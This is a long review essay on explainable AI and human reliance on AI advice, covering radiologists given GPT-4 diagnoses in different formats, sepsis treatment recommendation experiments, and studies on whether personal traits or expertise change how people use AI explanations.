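This evidence against fitting explanations to practice is weaker than it looks, because the researchers changed more than the explanation. They asked GPT-4 to diagnose each patient separately in each format, and its answers sometimes differed between formats.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass behind the eye and many more in her liver. The step-by-step answer correctly concluded that melanoma had started in the eye and spread. The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four other diseases, and left out melanoma. A radiologist who did better with the step-by-step answer on this case may have done so only because its diagnosis was correct.

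The table shows how far the quality of the advice varied.

| Format | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0–30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% | 2.5 points | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was factually correct.)

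Someone who always copied GPT-4's first answer would have scored 15 points higher with the reasoning than with the list. The actual gap between the two groups of radiologists was 9.7 points, so the difference in the accuracy of the advice is large enough to explain all of it. The gap between radiologists given the reasoning and those given only a diagnosis is harder to explain this way, because it was 7.2 points and the accuracy of the advice differed by only 5.

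Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice in two ways. First, they used a statistical model to control for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. With this adjustment, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with diagnosis only, and about 2.8 times as high as with the list. This supports a real effect of format but isn't conclusive, because GPT-4 made errors on different patients in different formats, and some wrong diagnoses are more plausible than others.

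The second was to look only at patients for whom all three formats were right, or all three were wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. The advantage of reasoning disappeared: radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with diagnosis only and 77.6% without AI. With accuracy this high, GPT-4 must have been right about nearly all of these patients. The comparison therefore shows that format matters little when the advice is good, but it provides almost no evidence of how well each format helps radiologists catch a mistake.

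When the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience, computer skills and familiarity with medical AI, the reasoning group's lead over the group without AI grew to 15.1 points. The article reports that the reasoning group's lead over the list group was no longer significant, but the figures are confusing because the same 7.0-point difference appears for two separate comparisons. When the researchers instead adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers, reasoning was 4.6 points better than no AI and the list was 4.8 points worse. Adjusting for length is strange, since length depends almost entirely on the format.

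With only 23 to 30 people each, the groups could also have differed in skill by chance. Nobody diagnosed any patients before receiving advice, so the researchers could not check this directly.

A cleaner experiment would fix each diagnosis, including some wrong ones, before writing it up in all three formats. Any difference in accuracy would then have to come from the format.

### Why a familiar list might mislead

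The most worrying figure in the table is how often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. They cite research showing that people tend not to notice missing branches in a fault tree, a branching diagram of the possible causes of a failure, such as a car not starting.

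This can explain only some of the errors. GPT-4's first answer was wrong for seven patients, and for three of them the correct diagnosis was second on the list. To diagnose those three patients correctly, a radiologist only had to choose the second diagnosis over the first, but apparently many did not. They may have assumed the list was ordered by probability, although GPT-4 had not calculated any probabilities.

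The researchers instead argue that step-by-step reasoning succeeded because it lets physicians check the argument and spot its flaws. The table only partly supports this. Radiologists followed wrong advice much less often with reasoning than with the list, but no less often than with the diagnosis alone. Reasoning did seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation contained errors, they followed it 94.0% of the time with reasoning and 81.2% of the time with the diagnosis alone. GPT-4 by itself was more accurate than the radiologists in any group, so nearly anything that made them agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

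### Did the list really fit how radiologists decide?

Simkute's framework recommends showing alternatives to experts who make high-risk decisions, and a differential diagnosis lists them. On this reading, the experiment is evidence against the framework, but the evidence is weak because the list also contained worse advice.

Someone who believes in fitting explanations to practice could reply that the list copied only the end product of a radiologist's thinking. A radiologist draws up a differential diagnosis from what she notices in the image, so she knows which observation suggested each disease. If GPT-4 gives her a finished list, she skips that work. Klein and colleagues warned against this kind of spoon-feeding. The step-by-step answer went through the evidence one piece at a time, which is closer to the cues that Simkute wants explanations to restore.

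The reply is reasonable, but it lets the theory explain either result. Its supporters can say that the reasoning did better because it matched clinical thinking, but they could also have credited a win for the list to its match with clinical practice. To test the theory, researchers would have to study how radiologists decide, then commit to a prediction about which format fits before seeing the results.

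The experiment also gave radiologists only one or two still images, whereas they usually scroll through a whole scan and go back to anything that looks odd. An explanation that pointed them to another part of the scan might have been more useful than any of the three formats, but the experiment could not test this.

### General and specialised radiologists

If the best explanation format depends on expertise, it might differ between general radiologists and those who specialise in a part of the body, such as the brain or abdomen. Spitzer and colleagues looked at 57 general radiologists on all 20 patients, and at 66 radiologists with a subspecialty on only the patients whose cases fell within it.

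Both groups were most accurate with step-by-step reasoning. General radiologists were significantly more accurate with it than with the list (p = 0.011), but its advantage over the diagnosis alone narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0504). Compared with having no AI, specialists gained 13.0 points with reasoning, 7.9 with the diagnosis alone and 3.7 with the list, and only the gain with reasoning was significant. The pattern was similar regardless of experience or computer skills.

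The results show no sign of a crossover, but the comparison was not very demanding. Participants could name several areas of work, so some counted as both general and specialised radiologists. All of them were experts by the standards of the earlier X-ray experiments. The study included no emergency physicians or medical students, so it doesn't show whether non-radiologists would do better with a different format.

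### When a good argument supports the wrong diagnosis

A study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 examined more directly whether expertise protects readers from persuasive explanations. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a team at Seoul National University Hospital had 10 readers with different levels of expertise interpret chest images from 100 patients. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that the readers first worked alone, then saw a language model's suggested diagnosis and its written argument for it.

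The suggestions came from two set-ups. GPT-5 received radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time. The researchers therefore had plenty of wrong diagnoses to study, many of them well argued.

One patient had a lump in her chest wall that doctors could feel, and the correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour. The model suggested a synovial sarcoma, a kind of cancer. Its rationale described the lump's position and its appearance on the scan, and scored four out of five for quality. Four of the five readers who saw it accepted the wrong diagnosis.

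Across all the cases, better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. The odds ratio for accepting a wrong suggestion was 1.71, which means a better rationale would raise a 50% chance of accepting one to about 63%. Greater expertise made readers less likely to accept wrong suggestions, with an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower a 50% chance to about 35%. Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

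Citations can also either help or mislead physicians. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians often gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. But those who were initially wrong switched to the model's correct answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't.

The Seoul researchers found that better rationales are more persuasive and, separately, that experts are harder to mislead. They conclude that explainability "benefits those able to critically appraise it", which would be close to a crossover, with rationales helping experts and harming everyone else. The reported results don't go quite that far. To show that expertise determines whether a rationale helps, the researchers would need to report how the effect of a better rationale changed with expertise, and have some readers see suggestions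 without any rationale. With only 10 readers, the effect of expertise could depend heavily on one or two people.

They do report one such interaction, for the model's confidence rather than its rationale. Readers generally made better use of suggestions when the model was more confident, but its confidence made less difference to experts. Similarly, in the 2024 experiment, non-radiologists benefited from boxes only when the AI's stated confidence was high. Both results hint that a confidence score has more influence on people who are less able to judge the image themselves. If so, a badly calibrated score would do the most harm to the decisions of non-specialists, such as the emergency physician on the night shift.

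### Whether to show the advice first

Because confident readers were better at resisting wrong advice, RT Medical recommends that physicians record their own diagnosis before they consult the model. When physicians see the advice could matter as much as how it is explained. In their experiments, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the advice along with the case, so the physicians may have looked for evidence that confirmed it instead of examining the whole X-ray.

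However, advice may help less if it is withheld at first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Later advice can still help, since Chanda's physicians first answered alone and then improved after seeing the model's answer. None of these experiments randomly assigned specialists and non-specialists to see the same advice early or late, so it is uncertain whether radiologists, who can form a good first impression, should get advice at a different point from physicians who can't.

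### Better questions from better readers

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what information the AI received. Physicians who use a chat assistant have to describe the image themselves, and an expert can describe it better. Schramm and colleagues studied this with difficult brain MRI scans, in work first released as *The Expertise Paradox*. They recruited four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents, and four neurology or neurosurgery residents without formal radiology training. For each of 40 cases, the readers wrote a description of the main finding for a language model.

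The model was more accurate when it worked from descriptions by more experienced readers. Those readers gained less from its help, according to AuntMinnie, presumably because they more often knew the answer already. Less experienced readers gained more, but *LLM support in brain MRI shows an expertise paradox* reports that even with its help they performed worse than the neuroradiologists.

Again, the groups differ in how much they gain, but there is no crossover. The difference does suggest a kind of help that the explanation experiments did not test: having the model ask about missing details before it suggests anything. Suppose a neurology resident describes a lesion as "a bright spot near the ventricle" and leaves out its shape, its borders and whether it takes up contrast dye. Even a clearly explained answer would be based on a poor description, so she might benefit more from being asked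 about those details first. A neuroradiologist who had already supplied them would only lose time.

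## Sepsis treatment: advice designed around physicians' reasoning

The imaging experiments could score a diagnosis as right or wrong, but the decisions intensive-care physicians make when treating sepsis are much harder to score. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure may fall too low to keep those organs supplied. Physicians can give fluid through a vein, or vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Later they may need to remove fluid with diuretics, which make the patient pass more urine. They review the plan every few hours, and each treatment affects what the patient needs next.

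All three treatments can do harm. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, for example, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm.

### Why guidelines don't settle the decision

The international Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines (2026) suggest giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is about two litres for a 70 kg patient. If the patient's organs are still short of blood after that, the guidelines suggest either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. They also suggest removing fluid once the emergency is over, but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

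In *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis*, Araghi (2026) reviews three large trials that compared giving more fluid with giving less after the initial treatment. None found a clear difference. In the American trial, 14.0% of patients on the restrictive plan died within 90 days, compared with 14.9% on the liberal one. Araghi argues that physicians should ask whether more fluid would make each patient's heart pump more blood, and whether the lungs and kidneys could cope with it. At any given moment, more fluid would not increase the heart's output in roughly half of unstable intensive-care patients.

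Physicians disagree a good deal about how to treat sepsis. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), a bedside simulation, physicians with the same information about a patient prescribed widely varying doses. They changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing an AI's suggestion. AI advice can clearly influence prescriptions, but it is hard to tell whether it improves them.

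### Taking part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from hospital records. The treatment advice came from the AI Clinician, a well-known model that sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers picked moments when the model's recommendation differed from the treatment clinicians had most often given to similar patients.

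The clinicians treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw a one-line recommendation. For the third, they also saw a feature attribution, a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the model grouped the patient. For the fourth, they saw a different chart, which showed five possible treatments, the model's score for each, and how often past clinicians had chosen it.

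Clinicians rated the feature chart 0.83 points more useful than the recommendation alone on a seven-point scale, and said it increased their confidence more. But they chose the same fluid and vasopressor plan as the model only about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw. Without any advice, they would have matched it 33% of the time.

The charts may also have made the work harder. Clinicians rated cases as more difficult with the treatment comparison than without AI. One clinician had assumed the model was using central vein pressure, found a kidney measurement on the chart instead, and spent effort guessing why. But the displays always appeared in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences between them.

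*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment that isolated the effect of the explanation. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for patients with and without advice from the AI Clinician. Advice alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour from what doctors prescribed unaided, and advice with a feature attribution shifted them by 85 mL an hour. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. The attribution was basic, and some doctors thought the factors it listed made no physiological sense, so a better explanation might have had more effect.

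Clinicians in the 2023 think-aloud study used the advice in four different ways, which the stable average did not show. Seven never let it influence a decision. Three followed each recommendation either completely or not at all, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve took some parts of a recommendation and changed, rejected or postponed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating.

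The model recommended fluid and a small dose of a vasopressor for one patient. A physician thought this was reasonable but preferred to start with fluid and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A study that recorded only acceptance or rejection could not classify this response well. Another physician already agreed with the model's broad plan and was glad to take the exact amount of fluid from the model.

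These patterns had little to do with seniority. Fifteen of the 24 clinicians were attending physicians, the most senior grade, as were five of the seven who ignored the advice and both clinicians who always accepted some of it. The numbers are too small to rule out a link, but Nagendran and colleagues also found no clear relationship between years of experience and following the AI. Designers therefore have little evidence for tailoring sepsis advice to job grade.

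Some of the clinicians' objections were about how well the model's advice fit clinical practice, rather than how it was explained. The model sometimes recommended 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which one physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before deciding, for instance by raising her legs to send more blood to the heart and seeing whether it pumped more. The model did not have the results of such tests, and a clearer explanation of its output would not have supplied them.

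### Eight kinds of information

If physicians use only parts of what an AI system displays, it makes sense to study those parts separately. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning cue as a single piece of AI-generated information that can influence someone's thinking. Examples include a recommendation, a risk score, and a note that the patient's heart rate is unusual.

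The researchers first followed six care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed clinicians afterwards. They then asked 25 fellows, physicians in the last stage of specialist training, to think aloud about four complicated patients. Each fellow had an AI display for three patients and none for the other. The display's information came from a model that found the 100 most similar cases in hospital records and summarised how clinicians treated them and what happened next.

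The table shows the eight kinds of cue and their main effects.

| Cue | Effect on the physician's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | None that the researchers could see |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Prompted a check of signs that seemed to conflict |
| Risk of death or of needing vasopressors | A very high or low risk confirmed a plan; a middling one encouraged a small trial treatment to learn more |
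| Difference in risk between plans | Helped physicians choose, or made them doubt their first plan; if there was no difference, they felt free to follow their usual practice |
| How common a plan was among past clinicians | A common plan was reassuring, while a rare one caused second thoughts |
| Whether past clinicians agreed on one plan | Agreement made that plan more attractive; disagreement suggested that there was no single right answer |
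| Mention of a plan | Made physicians consider it |
| Recommended plan | Physicians accepted it, adjusted it or found reasons to reject it |

Merely mentioning a treatment could have a large effect. One patient, Richard, was on two vasopressors and needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Of the 19 fellows whose display mentioned diuretics, 12 considered giving them, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. A list of treatments can steer a decision even if its designer intends it as neutral information.

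A cue could also lead physicians away from the treatment it seemed to support. The display for another patient, Deborah, flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be cautious with fluid. But a recent heart scan, recorded in her notes, had shown no valve disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag looked for more evidence about her heart and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre.

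Sivaraman and colleagues did not score these decisions, so it isn't clear whether Richard or Deborah would have been better off. Only five or six fellows saw each display for a given patient, and most displays combined several cues. The study is good evidence of how information can enter a physician's reasoning, but it can't show which information improves treatment.

### When physicians wanted help

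Physicians found AI information most useful when they had real discretion. They follow standard protocols for the first hours of sepsis, and there they mainly wanted the AI to confirm that they were doing the right thing. They were more interested in new information about later decisions, such as how much fluid to give or when to start withdrawing treatments from a patient who was improving.

Fellows also wanted to form their own impression before the AI pointed out unusual features, which fits the idea of recognition-primed decisions. They thought these flags would be most useful later, if the patient didn't improve and they had to reconsider.

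The fellows also wanted information related to their current goal. One considered the risk of death the only outcome that really mattered, while another rarely thought about these patients that way and was more concerned with getting them off vasopressors. In complex cases, fellows preferred figures from identifiable groups of similar patients over a general recommendation, and several disliked seeing treatments they would never have considered.

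All 25 fellows were at about the same career stage, yet what they found useful varied with the patient, the stage of treatment and their goals. This complicates the idea of matching an explanation to a type of user. A display designed for "the intensive-care physician" could help a physician at one point in a case and hinder her a few hours later.

### An experiment with 228 physicians

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much larger experiment that did score decisions. It used the same kind of model, which ranked 12 treatments by how many patients in the 100 most similar cases had died after receiving each.

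They first tested the model on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated that its recommendations would have led to better outcomes overall than the clinicians' actual decisions. But this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complicated case where physicians most want help, such as those in which very different treatments all seemed viable.

Part of the problem may be that clinicians tend to withdraw treatment from patients who are already recovering. Few of those patients die, so stopping treatment can look safer than it is. The researchers compared patients with similar severity scores, but a score can omit signs of recovery that a clinician would notice at the bedside.

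In the experiment, 228 US critical-care physicians each chose treatments for four to six complicated patients described in written cases, with AI advice for all but one. For each patient, they picked one of 14 to 16 plans, arranged in a grid with fluid options along one side and vasopressor options along the other. Five specialists who had not seen the AI's advice had already rated every plan from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if the physician chose a plan with the highest rating for that patient.

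The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats:

- **Recommended treatment** gave the single plan with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- **Options to consider** gave two or three plans with low estimated risk.
- **Options to avoid** gave one to three plans with the highest estimated risk.

The second and third formats were meant to leave more room for the physician's own reasoning. Earlier research had suggested that less directive advice would make people less likely to follow an AI's mistakes. A list of several options is also more likely to include a good one.

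| Advice | Optimal decisions | Estimate if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid (p = 0.002). They also did better than physicians given options to consider, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

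No format differed significantly from unaided decisions. The single recommendation came closest, with physicians making optimal decisions 56.3% of the time, 9.2 points more than the 47.1% they managed unaided (p = 0.077). Obeying the AI would have given them only 31.8%, but they could have achieved most of their improvement over that figure by ignoring it.

The researchers had originally planned to analyse the specialists' full seven-point ratings instead of counting optimal decisions. On those ratings, giving a single recommendation still did better than showing options to avoid, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The ranking of the formats is therefore less certain than the percentages suggest.

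### Moving to a neighbouring treatment

Poor advice did surprisingly little harm in the group with a single recommendation. To find out why, Sivaraman and colleagues looked at where physicians' choices fell on the grid. They called a plan adjacent if it matched the AI's plan on either fluid or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor would be an adjacent plan.

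Physicians who saw the AI's advice chose the exact plan it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so physicians sometimes made mistakes by following it.

Physicians chose an adjacent plan less often than unaided physicians did when the advice was good (21.3% compared with 48.7%) and more often when it was poor (38.8% compared with 25.5%), although the increase alone was not significant (p = 0.09). The difference between good and poor advice was significant (p < 0.001). When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

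The researchers call this advice adaptation. They think a surprising recommendation made physicians reassess the patient, and that the physicians then moved towards the AI's plan without accepting all of it. In one case, a patient named Margaret had a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. When physicians saw a single recommendation, the share who chose to give her fluid and add a vasopressor only if she didn't respond rose by 24 percentage points. The model could not have suggested this plan because its 12 options did not include conditional treatments.

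This is similar to the negotiating in the 2023 study, and the larger experiment adds evidence that it can protect patients from bad advice. But it doesn't prove that physicians could tell good advice from bad, because the same pattern would appear if they all moved one step towards the AI's recommendation without judging it. When the advice was good, nearly half would have started next to the recommended plan, so one step would take them onto it and adjacent choices would fall. When the advice was poor, most would have started further away, so one step would take them only to an adjacent plan and adjacent choices would rise.

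In that case, the benefit would depend on whether good treatments happen to lie next to the AI's poor recommendations. They often did in this experiment, but it had only six patients, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. A new experiment could include cases where every treatment next to a poor recommendation is also poor.

Physicians with the other formats adapted less. When given options to consider, they chose a listed plan 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and they were drawn to the list whether it was good or poor. When given options to avoid, they followed some harmful warnings. The share of physicians who chose good plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1% when the AI wrongly warned against those plans.

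### Does the simplest advice fit best?

Neither of the two less directive formats did better than the single recommendation, or detectably better than no AI. The theory behind them was plausible, and a designer who wanted to respect physicians' judgement might well have picked one of them. These results are evidence against choosing a format based only on a theory of reasoning.

Differences in the quality of the advice don't easily explain this. In the radiology experiment on diagnosis formats, the list did worst, but it also contained worse advice. In the sepsis experiment, always following the single recommendation or the options to consider would have led to almost equally poor results. Always following the advice on options to avoid would have led to better results, yet physicians who saw that advice made the fewest optimal decisions.

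One could still defend fitting advice to practice by arguing that the single recommendation was the best fit. Physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case, and a single plan is quick to read, leaving the rest of that time to check it against the patient. The fellows in the earlier study rarely weighed several plans unless the display encouraged it, so a list may have given physicians an extra task. One physician in the experiment was frustrated by "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Another 23 said that advice on what to avoid was less helpful than advice on what to do.

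This explanation is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said the AI had made them think harder about the case, though five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. Physicians shown a single recommendation were also more likely to report that the AI had made them doubt their plan. They did not rate their format as easier to use than the others, and nobody measured how much attention physicians paid to the patient's details.

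The explanation came after the results, the same problem as with the radiologists' list. Simkute's framework could have supported either format, since it recommends alternatives when the risk is high but one item at a time when experts are in a hurry.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about explanations, because the three formats changed which treatments the AI named, not the reasons for them. Twenty-three physicians, including some from each group, asked for the missing reasons. Nagendran and colleagues, however, kept the advice the same while adding an explanation, and found that the explanation made little difference to the doses.

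The experiment also cannot show whether novices need a different format. Of the 228 physicians, 78% called themselves experts in treating sepsis, and 92% had worked in intensive care for more than five years. Fifteen suggested that the AI might be more useful to less experienced colleagues. But physicians need to know enough to see what is wrong with a poor recommendation before they can adapt it, so a trainee might be more likely to accept it unchanged.

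## A comment filter and 149 reviewers: do personal traits matter?

Physicians at the same career stage differed in which AI information they found useful for treating sepsis, and seniority did little to explain who followed the advice. A designer might therefore fit explanations to individuals, by age or personality for example, rather than to groups. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* whether this kind of personalisation is a "rabbit hole", and their experiment is the best evidence so far that it might be.

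### Ten words from each comment

The experiment used an AI filter that labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic for a person to check. The researchers took comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and removed the most obscene and hateful ones, along with any too short or garbled to judge. That left 100 comments, and each reviewer had 20 minutes to check as many as possible.

For each comment, the screen showed the filter's label, its confidence and a feature attribution, which highlighted the ten words with the most weight and ranked them in a bar chart. One comment complained that people could no longer use "Bastard, a perfectly good word for centuries". "Bastard" had a weight of 0.829 towards toxic. The next word in the ranking, "perfectly", had 0.030 towards toxic, and "the" had 0.021 towards non-toxic. A reviewer could see that a single word had dominated the score, even though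 the writer was discussing the word rather than insulting anyone with it. She could then change the label, reduce the word's weight, or add a word the filter had overlooked.

The 149 reviewers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and were aged 18 to 67. They gave their age and gender, rated their experience with AI, and answered a ten-item personality questionnaire. It measured five traits: openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (self-discipline and hard work), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards unstable emotions).

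The researchers compared these eight characteristics with four outcomes: how actively reviewers looked for the filter's mistakes, how well they thought they understood it, how much they trusted it, and how well they actually understood it. They tested actual understanding with 12 questions, worth up to 15 points, about how the filter and its screen worked.

### Small effects of age and openness

The table shows how much of the variation between reviewers the eight characteristics accounted for together, after an adjustment for the number of characteristics.

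| Outcome | Variation accounted for | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0% | 0.908 |
| Perceived understanding | 5% | 0.047 |
| Actual understanding | 10% | 0.003 |
| Trust | 4% | 0.081 |

Only age and openness were significantly related to actual understanding. Reviewers scored about 0.55 points lower for each additional ten years of age, and 0.47 points lower for each additional point on the seven-point openness scale. A 56-year-old reviewer would therefore score about one point out of 15 lower than a 36-year-old with the same personality. Gender, experience with AI and the other four traits made no detectable difference.

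The result for age is fairly convincing (p = 0.005), but the one for openness is weaker (p = 0.026). Eight characteristics and four outcomes give 32 possible relationships, and chance would make one or two of them significant. It would also be odd if curious people understood the filter less well. Nimmo and colleagues note that the short questionnaire is less reliable for openness than for the other traits, and suspect it measured something else.

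Reviewers' ratings of their own understanding of the filter were almost unrelated to their test scores. The correlation was 0.014, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A designer who adjusted the explanation until each reviewer felt they understood the filter could easily have made no difference to what they knew about it.

### Why researchers keep looking for traits

Nimmo and colleagues suggest five reasons for the continuing interest in personal traits:

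- Explainable AI has grown apart from the fields that study people, so it misses what those fields have learned about which traits matter.
- Traits are easy to collect. Recruitment websites often supply age and gender, and researchers who have the data may as well use them.
- Traits offer an easy answer when one system works better than another and nobody knows why.
- Each paper on a trait encourages others on the same trait or a similar one.
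- Prominent researchers have said that explanations should suit the user, which others may take as permission to study any characteristic a user has.

These are plausible guesses about researchers' habits. They don't show that traits are unimportant, but they explain how the idea could survive without much evidence. In July 2026, *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction*, a review of psychological theories, still called for explanations tailored to people's knowledge, goals and "cognitive styles". It lists knowledge and styles together, though there is fairly good evidence that knowledge affects what people can learn from an explanation and much less evidence that styles do.

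A system that fitted its explanations to personality would also have to ask people to fill in a questionnaire, which is hardly worth their time unless they will use the system often. Even if older people do understand less, nobody has established what kind of explanation would help them more.

### What a single explanation can't show

The experiment did not test tailoring, because everyone saw the same style of explanation. Suppose conscientious and careless reviewers both average 10 points with the weighted words, and that with a written reason the conscientious ones would average 12 and the careless ones 8. The two groups would need different explanations, but an experiment with only the weighted words would show no difference between them.

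Even with the finding about age, the same style could still be best for everyone, because older reviewers might understand less with every style.

The results weaken one common argument for tailoring, which is based on the claim that people with different traits respond differently to explanations. In this experiment, they mostly responded alike. But judging the comments took no special skill, so the experiment can't show whether domain expertise matters. It also provides little evidence about AI expertise, since about 95% of the reviewers rated their experience between 1 and 4 on a scale that went up to 10.

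Running the study online may also have hidden some weak relationships. The researchers checked for inattentive reviewers but couldn't control where people did the task or how hard they tried, and careless answers make real patterns harder to detect.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on larger groups with more obvious differences, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators. This is sensible advice, though their experiment did not compare those groups.

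### A better personality test

Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, examined whether better measurement would change the result. Their final sample was also 149 people, but they used a 44-item personality questionnaire and a test of knowledge about machine learning. Participants judged from census records whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. They then judged them again with a model's prediction and a chart of how much each fact, such as education or occupation, contributed to it. The researchers chose borderline cases, and the model was right on only four of the eight.

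Like Nimmo and colleagues, the researchers looked for straight-line relationships and found almost none. Demographics, experience and personality, each taken as a set, did not significantly predict how often people changed their answers or relied on the model inappropriately.

Khadar and colleagues then tried models that allowed curved relationships and combinations of traits, and found several significant results. Conscientiousness, for example, predicted how much the AI's help changed people's confidence, but the curve rose sharply, dipped and rose slightly again. They take this as a sign that earlier research looked for patterns that were too simple. They may be right, but flexible models can also fit noise. The analysis was exploratory, so researchers would need to find the same curves in new data before designers could use them.

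People who scored higher on the knowledge test made fewer errors of over-reliance and under-reliance combined. But people who reported more experience with machine learning were more likely to say they leaned towards the AI's opinion. A designer who asked people about their experience instead of testing their knowledge might therefore trust the wrong ones to notice the model's mistakes.

### People trained in AI and the robot that displayed numbers

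AI expertise made a clearer difference in *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024). The experiment compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people of similar age and education who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language. Another only announced what it was doing, for example "I will move right". The third showed unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was.

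Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were. The robot that gave reasons tended to rank first in both groups. For people without AI knowledge, though, friendliness was the only quality on which they clearly preferred it to the robot that announced its moves.

The groups differed more over the other two robots. People without AI knowledge had about twice the odds of ranking the announcing robot higher, and the students had about twice the odds of ranking the numerical robot higher. The students considered the numerical robot more intelligent, although they found the announcing one easier to understand.

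The numbers could show which move the program ranked highest but not why. Still, the students often assumed that numbers must come from a sound method and would help them repair the robot if it failed. Some people in the other group were impressed because they could not understand the output. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

Giving the students numbers because they liked them could therefore have been a mistake, since their training gave them a reason to trust an explanation they could barely use. But the experiment measured only opinions, not decisions made with a robot's help. The students and the paid online participants may also differ in more than their knowledge of AI. Both groups tended to prefer the robot that gave reasons, so even their opinions offer little support for giving each group a different style of explanation.

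### When the situation matters more than the reader

In the survey by Ahn and colleagues, 698 people each read about one of six decisions and ranked six explanations of it. Overall, they preferred the complete explanation, which listed every cause. But people who read about a bank refusing a loan preferred the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with somebody who had been approved. Those who read about a driving app predicting a late arrival liked a comparison with an ordinary day about as much as the complete explanation.

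Personal traits had mostly small and indirect effects. For instance, men were somewhat more likely to describe themselves as rational decision-makers, and rational decision-makers felt slightly more motivated to look into the decision. The researchers assigned the situations at random, so there is good evidence that the situation changed which explanations people liked. In their written comments, though, 14 readers objected to comparisons with other people, while 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves. We don't know whether either group would have understood a decision better with its favourite explanation.

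*Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025), a smaller experiment, measured understanding at particular moments by having 69 people predict the moves of an AI that played an extended version of noughts and crosses. Of these, 34 saw the original explanations and 35 saw a version redesigned to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. The researchers also sorted people into two profiles, Abi and Tim. People with the Abi profile had at least three of five characteristics, such as avoiding risks with technology or gathering information thoroughly before acting.

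Hamid and colleagues measured how much worse the AI rated the move a person predicted than the move it actually made, whereas most studies would count each prediction as right or wrong. If the AI rated two moves equally and chose the one on the left, somebody who predicted the one on the right had still understood it. The two versions differed noticeably on six of the 17 predictions with this measure, but on only one when answers were counted as right or wrong.

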